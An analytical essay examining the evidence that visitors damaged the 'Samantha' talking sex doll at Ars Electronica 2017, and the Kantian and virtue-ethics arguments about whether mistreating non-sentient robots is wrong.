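# The damaged "Samantha" sex robot at Ars Electronica 2017 and the ethics of robot abuse

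## What happened to Samantha in Linz, and how good is the evidence?

Samantha is a life-size sex doll that talks and reacts to touch. The engineer Sergi Santos designed it, and his company, Synthea Amatus, sold it from Barcelona. In September 2017 Santos exhibited the doll at Ars Electronica, a media-art festival in Linz, Austria. Later that month he told British newspapers that visitors had broken two of its fingers and left it "heavily soiled". Papers as far away as India and New Zealand ran the story of a "molested" sex robot. Writers on robot ethics, such as the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, have since used the episode to ask whether a person can do wrong by mistreating a machine that feels nothing.

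How good an example the Samantha case is depends partly on what happened in Linz. The evidence is thin and consists of statements to the press by the doll's two makers, many rewrites of those statements, and one scholarly article that differs from them on several points.

Robot abuse is treatment of a robot that would count as aggression or cruelty if the target were a person or an animal. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a paper on protective responses to such treatment, similarly defines it as actions that "resemble human-on-human aggression", from verbal harassment to blows and deliberate destruction. The term does not imply that the robot suffers any harm. Sentience is the capacity to feel, especially pleasure or pain. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they have obligations to it. Nobody in the debate holds that Samantha could feel. The dispute is over what else,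 if anything, could make it wrong to mistreat the robot.

### The festival and the doll

*Artificial Intelligence*, the catalogue of the 2017 edition (Stocker, Schöpf and Leopoldseder, 2017), calls Ars Electronica a "Festival for Art, Technology, and Society", though many reports placed the incident at a "tech fair" or an electronics show. A company of the city of Linz organises the festival, which has existed since 1979. The 2017 edition ran from 7 to 11 September, and the organisers counted about 100,000 visitors at twelve venues, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *100.000 hatten heuer Lust auf das Ars Electronica Festival* (2017).

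Samantha was shown in "Artificial Intimacy", an exhibition curated by Claudia Falkinger in POSTCITY, a former postal distribution centre. The programme page, Ars Electronica's *Artificial Intimacy* (2017), lists the doll alongside a phone attachment that transmits kisses, a neural network that generates pornography and a mock hospital room for the dying. This was a curated show at an art festival, though the word "fair" has some basis, since the page also lists "products that are readily available on the market". On the opening day, Ars Electronica (2017) joked on its blog that the exhibition was the festival's "red-light district".

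The organisers' description of the doll matters for judging what visitors then did. In its text for the exhibit, Ars Electronica wrote that Samantha "likes to be touched" and has a romantic, a family and a sexy mode. Touches and kisses on the lips, breasts and vagina would move it out of family mode until it "wants to interact on a sexual level". Ars Electronica also claimed that the doll had a brain that emulates human excitement and an "Evoked Potential" that "controls how she feels about what is being done with her".

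This is sales language, and it seems to be Santos's own. The Quint's *Meet Samantha, A Sex-Doll That Can Respond To A Kiss Or Touch* quotes him using nearly the same sentences when he presented the doll to cameras in Barcelona. Without the talk of feeling, the passage appears to describe a stored value that changes with touch and selects the doll's next response. Digital Trends' *Meet Samantha* describes the product as essentially a chatbot with a body, which responds to a touch on the hand with a phrase such as "I love this".

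Samantha's hardware was modest. The trade magazine ETO, summarising a report in the Daily Star, lists 11 sensors and eight modes, five more than the festival mentioned. *Human–Robot Interaction and Sexbots*, a systematic review of research, places the sensors at the hips, shoulders, mouth and vagina. The skin was thermoplastic elastomer, a soft plastic. Press reports from 2017 gave prices from £3,000 to more than $5,000. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2019) later found the company's dolls on sale for 6,000 euros, and quoted an expert on robotics and gender who said that nobody could yet buy a true sex robot, only dolls with some robotic elements. The term "sex robot", used in most of the headlines, therefore overstates what was exhibited.

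### Five accounts of the damage

News of the damage broke more than two weeks after the festival closed. An earlier Daily Mail piece, relayed by the NZ Herald, describes the doll working at the festival, where it hugged, moaned and reacted to touch. By 28 September British outlets were carrying Santos's complaint. *'Heavily soiled' sex robot sent for repairs after being molested*, in The Asian Age, has the fullest set of quotations, gathered from Metro, the Daily Star and the Daily Post on 30 September. "The people mounted Samantha's breasts, her legs and arms," Santos said. He blamed visitors who "did not understand the technology and did not have to pay for it", and said they had behaved "like barbarians". He shipped the doll home for cleaning and repair. The software still worked, and Santos said, "Samantha can endure a lot, she will pull through."

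His partner Arran Lee Squire, a British engineer who had helped develop the doll, sounded milder. Squire told the Daily Post that people had "become over-excited and treated her like a sex doll", though he did not consider it one. He gave a longer account to the Bangor Mail, a local paper in north Wales.

Two online articles, Brown's *A.I. Sex Robot ‘Soiled’ by ‘Barbarians’ at Austrian Tech Show* in the magazine Inverse and Comic Sands' *Samantha the Sex Robot Needed Repairs After a Trade Show*, added their own details about the circumstances.

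The scholarly account comes from Bettina Vitzthum, a doctoral student at LMU Munich, in *Sex-Dolls and War-Machines*, an article on gender in android design. She describes the doll sitting on a pink couch in the middle of a dimly lit room, dressed in white leggings and a white crop top. Visitors had to prove they were over eighteen and could then touch the doll freely.

| Account | Date | Damage | Who was watching |
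|---|---|---|---|
| Santos, in Metro and the Daily Star | September 2017 | two broken fingers; "heavily soiled" | not stated |
| Squire, in the Bangor Mail | 2017 | neck and mouth | the makers had left the doll on display on the last day and found the damage afterwards |
| Brown | October 2017 | two broken fingers; "heavily soiled" (quoting Santos) | the makers, who stepped in and took the doll away |
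| Comic Sands | not given | neck and mouth; makers later replaced some sensors | nobody, on the third day, at a company "booth" |
| Vitzthum | about 2020 | broken fingers, dented breasts | two guards at the entrance and a supervisor in the room |

Some of these differences may be harmless. A doll can have broken fingers, a damaged neck and dents, and each speaker may have mentioned what struck them most. Squire's absence is also compatible with the guards Vitzthum mentioned, since festival staff may have watched the room while the makers were away. Comic Sands may then have turned "the makers were away" into "without supervision". A reporter may have inferred the "third day" from Squire's mention of two days and a last day. The exhibition was open on all five days of the festival, so either the doll was on show for only part of it or someone was imprecise.

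Brown's version is harder to reconcile with the rest, because the makers cannot both have broken up the scene and discovered the damage later. Squire's account is more credible, since he was describing his own movements and his version is less dramatic, while Brown names no source for the intervention.

If Squire was right, however, Santos probably did not see people mounting the doll but inferred it from the doll's condition when it came back. ("Mounted" is an odd verb for breasts and arms, and may be a result of translation.) Squire's own statement in Comic Sands is a similar inference: when the doll returned, "it was clear she had been roughly treated".

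### What the newspapers had to go on

The news reports of damage rely on what these two men said. The NZ Herald ran a typical rewrite, which put "molested" in quotation marks, referred to a "tech fair" and repeated Santos's remarks to Metro, but included nothing from the festival or a visitor. Fox News was more restrained and wrote only that, according to news reports, people had "manhandled" the doll too much.

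Both men had a product to sell, which is a reason to want a second source, and the newspapers offered none. The doll had just gone on sale in Britain, and the Daily Star, one of the papers that carried Santos's complaint, also ran a feature on the doll's arrival in a Kent sex shop. Squire told the Bangor Mail that media interest had brought sales. This doesn't show that either man invented or exaggerated anything, and news that a £3,500 doll breaks when people handle it is not ideal advertising.

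Vitzthum may have visited the room or spoken to someone who had, because she reports details that are missing from the news stories above, including the dented breasts, the age check and the guards. A festival photograph that she reproduces could have been her source for the couch and the clothes, but probably not for the security arrangements. She does not say how she learned these details, and she cites no source for the damage. She also calls Santos Brazilian, while a Reuters caption identifies him as Catalan. She writes that a BBC article "somewhat exaggerating the damage" set off the stories about groups of men assaulting the doll. No such BBC article has been found, so her explanation of how the story grew is unconfirmed, but the rest of the evidence fits her view that it did grow.

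There is no known statement by the festival about the damage in English, German or Spanish. Its director, Gerfried Stocker, said at the closing press conference that the organisers were very satisfied, and the Salzburger Nachrichten report of the conference does not mention the doll. But it took place on the Monday morning, and the exhibition stayed open until six that evening. If the damage happened on the last day, as Squire's account suggests, the organisers may not have known of it yet.

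No eyewitness has surfaced either. The festival had 445 accredited or visiting media representatives from 37 countries, and one of them might have noticed a crowd attacking an exhibit. The art critic Annick Bureaud saw the exhibition and, in a blog post written after she returned home, dismissed most of it as new porn and sex objects (Bureaud, 2017). She remarked that she had not asked whether one could "beat and slam the female doll without destroying the mechanism". She reports no damage or rough behaviour, although she could easily have missed both on a single visit.

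### How "people" became "a group of men"

Santos and Squire, as quoted in the papers, both spoke of "people" and "the people". The Asian Age attributed the damage to "the male visitors" without giving a source. *The damage to Samantha the sex robot shows male aggression being normalised* (Norris, 2017) cited that day's reports and referred to "a group of men". *Samantha’s suffering* (Brooks, 2018) repeated the report of molestation as fact half a year later. It is quite possible that most of the people who touched the doll were men, but no account gives their number, identifies any of them, or offers evidence that they acted together.

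The word "soiled" went through a similar change. Santos did not say what the dirt was in any of the quotations above. *14 thoughts on the death of a sex robot* (Bush, 2017), a satirical list in the New Statesman, nevertheless refers to "fluid in the robot", and much of its comedy depends on readers taking this to be sexual. Bush also repeatedly asks, sensibly, how this could have happened in a public space, in front of other people. If Vitzthum is right about the supervisor inside the room, the sexual reading is even harder to believe. The dirt may simply have come from many strangers touching the robot's white clothes and soft, pale plastic.

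The breakages may also have come from ordinary handling. Comic Sands reported, without giving a source, that thousands of people queued to meet the doll. Even a few hundred visitors, each squeezing a hand or a breast as invited, might have broken its fingers and left dents without intending harm. The reported damage is also consistent with a few people being deliberately brutal. The difference matters for the ethics because wear from permitted handling would not be robot abuse. The philosophical arguments apply only if someone treated the doll roughly on purpose, and nobody has documented such a person in Linz.

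### The withdrawn "dummy mode" story

A later story about the same doll gives some idea of how much checking went on in this chain of reporting. In June 2018 the Daily Mirror reported that Santos had presented a new feature, "dummy mode", at the Life Science Centre in Britain. The doll would stop responding if a user treated it aggressively or disrespectfully. The Daily Mail based its story on the Mirror's, and other outlets followed. Dazed's *One of the world’s most famous sex robots* said the robot could now revoke its consent. Lifestyle.INQ's *Sex robot Samantha shuts down when harassed or 'not in the mood'* (2022), which also relies on the Mail, linked the feature to the Me Too movement and is still online.

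The technology site Gizmodo also ran the story, then took it down. According to Gizmodo's *Editor's Note*, Santos contacted the site to say that there was no dummy mode and that nobody had demonstrated one. The editors then asked two other panellists and one of the organisers, and none of them remembered the announcement. The Mirror's reporter stood by his work. Gizmodo concluded that it could not independently verify key parts of the story and should have tried to do so before publication.

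Santos denied the story in 2018 but was its source in 2017, so the withdrawal does not disprove the damage in Linz. It does make repetition weaker evidence, because ten outlets reporting the same facts may all be relying on one tabloid reporter's notes. If the reporter misunderstood Santos in 2018, others could have misquoted him the year before. That is somewhat less likely because Squire separately confirmed that his partner had called the visitors "barbarians", and no denial by Santos of the 2017 quotations has surfaced.

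### Grading the claims

There is good evidence that the doll came back from Linz with some damage. Both makers described the damage, Vitzthum gave a detail missing from the press coverage, and no one is known to have contradicted them.

Accounts differ on which parts broke and how the robot was supervised. The simplest reconstruction is that festival staff were in charge of the room while the makers were away, but this combines Squire's account with Vitzthum's, and neither confirms the other.

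No witness or physical evidence supports the claim that a group of men sexually assaulted the doll, and the phrases "molested" and "group of men" don't appear in any of the quotations from Santos or Squire.

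## Does cruelty to a machine make people crueller to each other?

Suppose a visitor in Linz did break Samantha's fingers on purpose. The doll felt nothing, but the act might still have been wrong because of its effect on the visitor. People who get used to being rough with something that looks human may become rougher with human beings. Writers on robots usually take this idea from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who applied it to animals.

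### Kant on old dogs and lifeless things

In the *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as a listener's notes, Kant holds that people have no direct duties to animals, because animals are not self-conscious and exist as means to human ends. But if a dog has served its master faithfully and is now too old to work, the master ought to keep it until it dies. If he shoots it, he fails in no duty to the dog, but he damages the humanity he ought to show other people. Anyone who treats animals cruelly, Kant thinks, "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He illustrates this with a series of engravings by Hogarth, in which a child who torments animals grows up to run over a child with his cart and finally to commit murder. Kant also believed that England kept butchers and doctors off juries because the sight of death had hardened them.

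He published a shorter version in §17 of the Doctrine of Virtue, part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), this is the only text on animal ethics that he authorised himself. Kant writes in §17 that cruelty to animals dulls compassion for their suffering and so gradually weakens a disposition that helps people behave morally towards each other. He still allows people to slaughter animals painlessly and to work them hard within the limits of their strength.

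The duty is owed to humankind in the lectures but to oneself in the book. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, suspects that the note-taker confused the terms and thinks Kant meant a duty to oneself in the lectures too.

Kant also argues in the book that an urge to destroy beautiful lifeless things in nature, such as crystals, goes against a person's duty to himself. The urge weakens the ability to love something without wanting to use it, which Kant thought prepares people for morality. This argument is hard to apply to a doll. As Timmermann points out, Kant never mentions a duty not to destroy manufactured objects, perhaps because he thought destroying them was psychologically harmless. Samantha's makers also built the doll to be used, so it is a poor example of something to love without wanting to use it.

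In the lectures, Kant also gives a simpler rule about objects: people should not destroy what someone else could still use. "He need, of course, pay no heed to the thing itself," Kant adds, but he should consider his neighbour. This rule would protect Samantha in the same way as any other usable object, such as a bicycle.

### From dogs to robots

An indirect duty, in Kant's sense, is a duty that a person owes to human beings, including himself, concerning an animal or thing. In Timmermann's example, someone who can pay a debt only by cheque has an indirect duty to write one, although writing cheques is not good in itself. Similarly, the duty to treat animals well would disappear if neglecting them did not damage our moral capacities.

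A thing has indirect moral standing if its treatment matters morally only because of how that treatment affects people or what it shows about them. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) calls this a "weak" form of moral standing, in contrast to the direct standing of a moral patient.

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, applied Kant's argument to social robots, which are designed to interact with people. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), she asked whether the law might give robotic companions limited protection modelled on animal-abuse laws. She summarised Kant's view as being that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves, and added: "This logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions."

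Coeckelbergh treats such robots as "Kantian dogs", which we may have reason not to abuse even if we assume that nobody can wrong them. But he thinks an argument from character is stronger than Kant's because it would apply even if the abuser never harmed a person.

The robot version of Kant's argument can be put in four steps:

1. People owe it to each other to keep their humane dispositions in good order.
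2. Rough treatment of human-like things weakens those dispositions.
3. Some robots are human-like enough to have this effect.
4. So people should not treat those robots roughly.

In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023), the philosopher Tobias Flattery defends a similar argument against several critics. His version includes robots that resemble animals, and its causal claim is more cautious than Kant's. Kant wrote as if shooting one dog damages the man who does it, while Flattery claims only that we become more likely to treat people badly if we *regularly* treat such robots badly.

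Flattery assumes the first premise, and few people would deny it. The worry is that it would rule out too much. Heavy drinking and stressful jobs such as policing may also make people treat each other worse, and banning them all would go too far. Flattery replies that other considerations can outweigh the duty, and that only robots closely resembling people or animals are of much concern. Kant seems to have reasoned similarly about butchers, since he thought slaughtering animals hardened them but still permitted it. I think this is a good defence of a moral duty, but a law against robot abuse would need more support.

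The Kantian argument may also fail to condemn robot abuse. Timmermann quotes the philosopher Allen Wood's objection that if torturing puppies happened to make us kinder to people, perhaps by venting our aggression, Kant's argument would apparently make it a duty to torture them. That conclusion is absurd because the puppies suffer. But if hitting dolls made people gentler, the argument would recommend hitting them, and this wouldn't be absurd because there would be no victim. In a talk reported in MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*, Darling said that robot abuse might desensitise people or might give them an outlet, and that it is very hard to find out which. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, a claim about psychology.

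### A doll does not suffer, and people know it

The most obvious objection is that a doll, unlike a dog, doesn't suffer. Flattery answers that Kant condemned the master because of how he got used to responding to an animal that resembles human beings in some ways, not because of the dog's pain. This is a fair reading of Kant, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. According to §17, cruelty dulls compassion for suffering, and someone who is sure that a doll isn't suffering may feel no compassion for it in the first place.

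Paula Sweeney made a related objection in 2022. As Flattery quotes her, we believe that pain causes an animal's pain behaviour, and we explicitly believe that pain does not cause a robot's. If she is right, a habit of smashing robots might never become a habit of hurting things that feel.

Flattery replies that people's moral reactions often don't follow their beliefs. His best-known example is a workshop in which Darling gave groups of people Pleos, toy robots shaped like baby dinosaurs. After the groups had played with them for about 45 minutes, she told them to punish the robots and then destroy them. In Flattery's account, every participant refused. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* adds that one reluctant man eventually struck a Pleo with a hatchet, and that the room then fell silent. In an extract from her book, published by Built In as *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*,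 Darling describes comforting a Pleo herself when it hung its head, although she knew exactly what its makers had programmed it to do.

In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicked its robot dog, Spot, to show that it could keep its balance, and many viewers objected. In an experiment by Darling and two colleagues, people hesitated more before striking a small bug-like robot if it came with a name or a story. YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015) reports that people with high empathy responded most to the named robot. Here empathy affects how people treat robots, whereas the Kantian argument depends on the treatment of robots affecting empathy. Darling told the magazine that she would like to find out whether robots could change people's habits around empathy, which suggests that she regarded this as an open question.

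Flattery is therefore right that knowing a robot is a machine does not stop people from reacting to it. But his argument also requires that people who repeatedly suppress these reactions lose some of their sensitivity to human beings, and none of the examples tests this. People can learn narrow exceptions. A surgeon gets used to cutting into bodies without becoming indifferent to pain, though Kant thought doctors became hardened. Somebody who has stopped wincing when a robot falls over may have learned only that a falling robot is nothing to worry about.

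In *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, Zuckerman (2013) describes a talk by Darling at which the question came up whether we would worry as much about people torturing stuffed animals. Darling cited evidence from the psychologist Sherry Turkle that children distinguish robots from stuffed animals. This supports treating robots as a special case, but it also slightly weakens the claim that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people, since children who can tell a robot from a stuffed animal can perhaps learn to tell it from a person.

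### Comparisons with video games and animal cruelty

No known study shows that mistreating robots has a lasting effect on how people treat each other. Flattery wrote in 2023 that he knew of no study showing any causal link, and the newer experiments described below did not test for one. Both sides therefore argue by analogy.

Critics point to research on violent video games, which has not settled whether the violence carries over into real life. Flattery cites a 2020 American Psychological Association resolution that associates violent games with more aggression and less empathy, and a 2019 study that found no link to aggression. He accepts that nobody has established a link to real violence, but he finds this unsurprising because no ethics board would approve an experiment that gave players the chance to assault somebody. He adds that a robot's body probably makes it seem more lifelike than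 a character on a screen.

These replies show that the game research does not refute the second premise, but they give it only modest support. Experimenters could have people mistreat a robot for several weeks and then measure milder outcomes than assault, such as rudeness or unwillingness to help a stranger. Until someone does this, the results on games are a reason to expect any effect of robot abuse to be hard to detect.

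Flattery prefers the comparison with cruelty to animals, which considerable evidence links to violence against people. Sweeney objects that the link does not show which causes which. Flattery concedes this, and that a lack of empathy could sometimes explain both, but argues that abusing animals might still entrench that trait. This is plausible for animals. However, people who torture a dog usually know that it suffers, whereas people who kick a robot need not be willing to make anything suffer. How far the animal evidence applies to robots therefore depends on the original dispute about whether appearances or beliefs shape our habits.

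### What the 2025 and 2026 experiments measured

The third premise, that some robots are human-like enough, has better support. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* describes an experiment with 201 people, recruited online, whose average age was about 44. Each watched one of three roughly 35-second videos of robot abuse. They then rated the robot and their own feelings, and software used their webcams to detect angry facial expressions. The figures are averages for each group.

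| Robot | Treatment in the video | Perceived humanness | Reported anger | Reported guilt | Brief angry expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "Spider" | a person breaks off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged "Two-Foot" | people kick and push it until it falls | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid made by Unitree | people hit, shove and taunt it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

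Viewers reported clearly more anger at the abuse of the two more human-like robots. The result for guilt is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the difference between the humanoid and the spider was not statistically significant. Viewers' facial expressions also did not fully match their ratings, since they showed hardly more anger at the abuse of the humanoid than at the abuse of the spider.

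Another problem with the experiment is that the videos differed in more than the robots. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) mention in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* that the people in the two-legged and humanoid videos were laughing as they kicked and pushed, while some viewers of the spider video thought they were watching a test of how the robot coped with damage. Some of the extra anger may therefore have been a response to people who looked like bullies rather than to the type of robot they were kicking.

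The 2026 paper reports the same number of participants, average age and split between men and women, so it is almost certainly a second analysis of the same experiment. It divides viewers into two groups by how much more moral weight they gave to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. The type of robot affected anger in much the same way in both groups. Among the 68 more traditional viewers who saw one of the human-like robots, roughly 40% supported some legal protection for robots and 60% opposed it.

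Several participants believed that cruelty to machines carries over to people. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" one asked. This shows that the Kantian argument has popular appeal, but the experiment did not test whether it is right. Participants only watched abuse, for half a minute, and nobody checked how they treated people afterwards. If anything, their anger suggests that watching someone abuse a robot can arouse concern as well as dull it.

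### The argument applied to Linz

Samantha probably looked more like a person than any of the three robots in the videos. But the argument also depends on how a robot behaves, and Samantha is a weaker example in that respect. A Pleo hangs its head when someone mistreats it, so a person who continues has to override a sympathetic reaction. The published descriptions of Samantha's responses don't mention any display of pain, so a visitor who squeezed its hand too hard may have had no such reaction to override.

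The festival invited visitors to touch the doll, and touching it was also not rough treatment in the sense of the second premise. Each visitor's contact was presumably brief, so it does not fit Flattery's word "regularly" well. His argument applies better to someone who buys such a doll and mistreats it at home for years.

If any visitor was rough with the doll, nobody knows why. They could have been curious, clumsy, showing off to friends or cruel. Breaking something by accident does not make a person callous, and a cruel visitor may have been cruel before arriving, in which case the damage would be a result of that cruelty and not its cause. If somebody broke the fingers deliberately, Kant's rule about useful objects gives a more secure reason to object, because Santos had to pay for the repair and later visitors could have found the doll broken.

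Flattery himself thinks the argument is incomplete as a case for giving robots rights. If lifelike robots put people at risk by eroding our good habits, we should first consider making the robots less lifelike. His principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", is that designers should, other things being equal, make robots seem as little able to feel as possible. Leaving the circuits visible would not be enough, because people react to lifelike behaviour even when they know it comes from a machine.

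Defenders of robot protection have two replies. One, which Flattery accepts, is that a lifelike robot may do enough good to justify the risk, for instance in health care. The other is that companies may make such robots whatever philosophers recommend, "if only because toy companies like to make money", as Zuckerman writes in Smithsonian Magazine. In that case, rules about how people treat the robots may be the best remaining option.

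The health-care reply does little to justify Samantha. Santos built the robot to respond to sexual touch, and the festival advertised it as having feelings about that touch. Under Flattery's principle, the makers and organisers would have to justify that design and description before anyone blamed the visitors.

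## What does mistreating a robot say about a person's character?

Virtue ethics, a family of moral theories that judge conduct by the character it shows or forms, offers a way to condemn robot abuse without predicting anyone's later behaviour. Suppose a visitor in Linz had laughed while bending back Samantha's fingers. A virtue ethicist could criticise him for enjoying it, even if he treated every person well for the rest of his life.

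The approach combines two claims that are easy to confuse: that abusing a robot reveals a vice the person already has, and that it forms a vice or makes an existing one worse. The first is about the person's present character and depends on what the act expresses. The second is causal, so it needs much the same evidence as Kant's argument about the dog, although a virtue ethicist would count a ruined character as bad even if nobody else suffered from it. Some writers make both claims. *Sympathy for Dolores* (Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald, 2019) says that mistreating a robot "both expresses and reinforces" bad traits.

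### Why Sparrow condemns cruelty but does not praise kindness

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, relies on the first claim alone. Cappuccio and colleagues credit his one-page 2016 conference paper, *Kicking a robot dog*, with the view that abuse reveals a moral defect in the abuser. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) sets out the argument at length. Sparrow avoids the claim that cruelty to robots carries over to people, because the long dispute about violent media has already divided his audience and he expects neither side to change its mind.

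Sparrow argues that vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. If only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, then enjoying it shows cruelty, whatever the robot feels. He asks readers to imagine a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man speaks politely to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist and wrong. The example is persuasive, but much of its force comes from seeing the man treat two similar machines differently when only their colour explains why, and a single damaged doll allows no such comparison.

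In January 2023 a woman on a night out in Brisbane kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head. Sparrow (2023) used the incident to restate his view in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* He argued that damage to property cannot fully explain why robot abuse disturbs people, because they are also disturbed when owners abuse their own robots. But he called the woman's impulse "quintessentially human" and suggested that some hostility to robots in public places may be a healthy sign in a democracy, because such machines are increasingly used to spy on people and police them. So even on Sparrow's view, the same kick can express quite different attitudes depending on who gives it.

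Sparrow's most disputed claim is that kindness to a robot is no virtue. He sees nothing to admire in patting a robot dog every day, taking it for walks and speaking to it gently. He gives two explanations for this asymmetry between kindness and cruelty.

Sparrow argues that we are right to be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice, because there are more ways to be bad than good and overlooking a vice harms a community more than overlooking a virtue. We also judge a failed attempt at murder to be nearly as bad as murder, but give a failed attempt to help much less credit than real help. If the attempt to help never had a chance of working, we start to doubt that the person meant well. Sparrow says that an attempt to be cruel to a robot is bound to fail, but still expresses a cruel disposition.

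The second explanation relies on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for knowing what is worth doing in a given situation and how to do it. Aristotle thought every virtue required it. A person with practical wisdom would know that robots cannot benefit from kindness, and would direct it to creatures that can. Vice does not require practical wisdom. Sparrow's abstract also mentions the moral significance of self-deception. He does not develop the term later, but he seems to mean that anyone who is "kind" to a robot has lost sight of the difference between a representation and the real thing, which spoils a virtue but is compatible with vice. He allows an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog. He also accepts that wincing when somebody kicks a robot dog can show real kindness, because the concern may be for dogs.

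Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, rejects the asymmetry. He argues that deliberate wrongdoing also takes knowledge of the world, so ignorance should be an obstacle to vice as well as to virtue. He adds that a person could practise kindness on a robot to become kinder to people, much as pilots learn to fly in a simulator. This second reply partly misses Sparrow's point. Sparrow doesn't deny that such practice might work, but he argues that it is not yet kindness, just as using a simulator is not yet flying.

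The comparison with attempted murder is more open to objection. A bungling murderer believes he might kill someone, but a person who kicks a robot usually knows he cannot hurt it, so he isn't trying to cause pain. He is only enjoying pretend cruelty, and Sparrow has to say that this enjoyment is vicious in itself. That is plausible for someone who savors a robot's cries but much less so for every player of a violent video game, and Sparrow's principle seems to need a way to distinguish the two.

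Sparrow regretted in 2020 that he had not tested how many people shared his intuitions, though audiences at his talks mostly seemed to. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues ran the first such experiment in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). They gave 146 American adults short descriptions of people treating robots anywhere from very badly to very well. Each participant read four descriptions from one of ten levels of treatment and rated the person's prudence, justice, courage and temperance, then how permissible the action was. If Sparrow's intuitions were common, the virtue ratings should fall steeply for cruelty and rise only slightly for kindness. Wang and colleagues found no such pattern and concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

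They base this on the curve that best fitted the ratings, a cubic they call symmetrical. But a cubic curve need not be centred on the neutral point between good and bad, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Stronger evidence is that allowing a single bend in the line, as Sparrow's hypothesis would require, hardly improved the fit. For courage, the share of variation explained rose only from 48.9% to 49.2%. However, the three questions about permissibility agreed poorly with one another (a reliability score of 0.29, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the horizontal axis of these graphs is unreliable. The experiment casts doubt on how widely people share Sparrow's intuition, but it can't show whether the intuition is correct, and he was arguing that people *should* judge this way.

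### Why a robot might differ from a punchbag

Nobody thinks worse of boxers for hitting punchbags, so a virtue ethicist has to explain why hitting a robot is different. Sparrow argues that robots represent people and animals. If you found your former partner gleefully taking a baseball bat to a robot made in your image, he says, you would draw conclusions about how they felt about you. But you might draw the same conclusions if they were hitting a punchbag with your photograph on it, so his argument explains why the treatment of some objects matters without showing that robots are special.

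Cappuccio and colleagues try to explain what is special about social robots by combining virtue ethics with social recognition theory, which holds that people develop a sense of who they are partly through being acknowledged by others. A car or a weapon may give its user great power, but it does not acknowledge him. Social robots appear to, because their designers build them to respond to people and invite social responses. The relationship is one-sided, since the robot understands nothing, but the person's reactions are real and draw on the same habits he uses with other people.

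The corruption they fear begins with a sense of entitlement. A robot owner has complete control over something that seems to have a mind but never judges or questions him. He may get used to being a master without the wisdom or accountability that authority ought to require. They think knowing that the robot is a machine would not protect him, because much of character consists of habits that form without reflection. They doubt that people can keep their relationships with robots and humans separate, as a purely rational owner could.

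Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that robots deserve moral consideration but have no rights. They call robots "moral patients", which is a confusing term here. They also say that our obligations need not be owed to the robots and that mistreatment is bad for the user, so they are defending indirect moral standing.

Their account of corruption concerns how mistreating a robot shapes a person's character, and they acknowledge that it has little support. They write that systematic long-term studies of people's relations with robots are still lacking, and they rely mainly on a description of how recognition usually works between people. Virtue ethics is no better supported than Kant's argument on this point.

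Cappuccio and colleagues also admit, but do not resolve, a paradox they call "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing". Makers encourage users to see a social robot as something like a person and to become attached to it, but they also sell it as a tool that exists to obey. The more autonomous the robot seems, the more owning it resembles owning a slave. Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that it might even corrupt the owner more than human slavery did, because a slave should at least trouble the master's conscience, while the owner of a machine has an excuse to feel nothing. One way out is to make robots less lifelike, as Flattery recommends, but then they would be poor companions for the children, patients and elderly people they are meant to help. The other is to encourage users to care about robots, but this could leave people too attached to dispose of them and might deepen the contradiction.

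Samantha, which was advertised as having feelings, fits the paradox rather well. It fits both the argument about corruption and Flattery's argument less well, because brief contact at an exhibition is unlikely to shape habits. Cappuccio and colleagues excuse a worker whose job is to kick walking prototypes to test their stability, partly because he has never formed a social relationship with them. A festival visitor had hardly formed one with Samantha either, but unlike the worker, he was not doing a job that required rough treatment.

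### Coeckelbergh on practices and bodies

Mark Coeckelbergh brought the Samantha case into this debate in 2020, when he discussed the vandalised doll alongside the robot that Boston Dynamics employees kicked and a robot that children abused in a Japanese shopping mall. He thinks virtue ethics can explain why such treatment seems wrong, but he finds the usual version too narrow because it focuses on one person at one moment, and mostly on that person's mind.

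Coeckelbergh widens the argument with an idea from Alasdair MacIntyre, the philosopher who wrote *After Virtue*. MacIntyre defines a practice as an established cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as medicine or chess. People acquire virtues by learning to meet those standards alongside others. Coeckelbergh argues that people can learn vices through practices too. When a child kicks a robot, he says, we should ask what the child has learned at home, at school or at the football club, because the fault may lie partly there.

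Coeckelbergh takes his account of the body from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used the word *habitus* for the way a social order becomes ingrained in people's tastes, posture and movements without anyone intending it. Coeckelbergh compares this to choreography. Someone who kicks a robot carries out a movement that his surroundings have taught him, so the vice is in how he moves as well as in what he thinks. He remains responsible and can change, but changing will take new physical habits and usually help from other people. The account connects the act to the history behind it, and Coeckelbergh insists that it does not predict how the abuser will treat human beings.

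He concludes that molesting a sex robot may be wrong partly because of what the act suggests about the individual and partly because of the setting that produces it. As examples of that setting, he names the practice of using women for sex as though they were machines and the way some intimate relationships are organised. He also thinks the gestures themselves are wrong, because people learn somewhere to treat others as objects.

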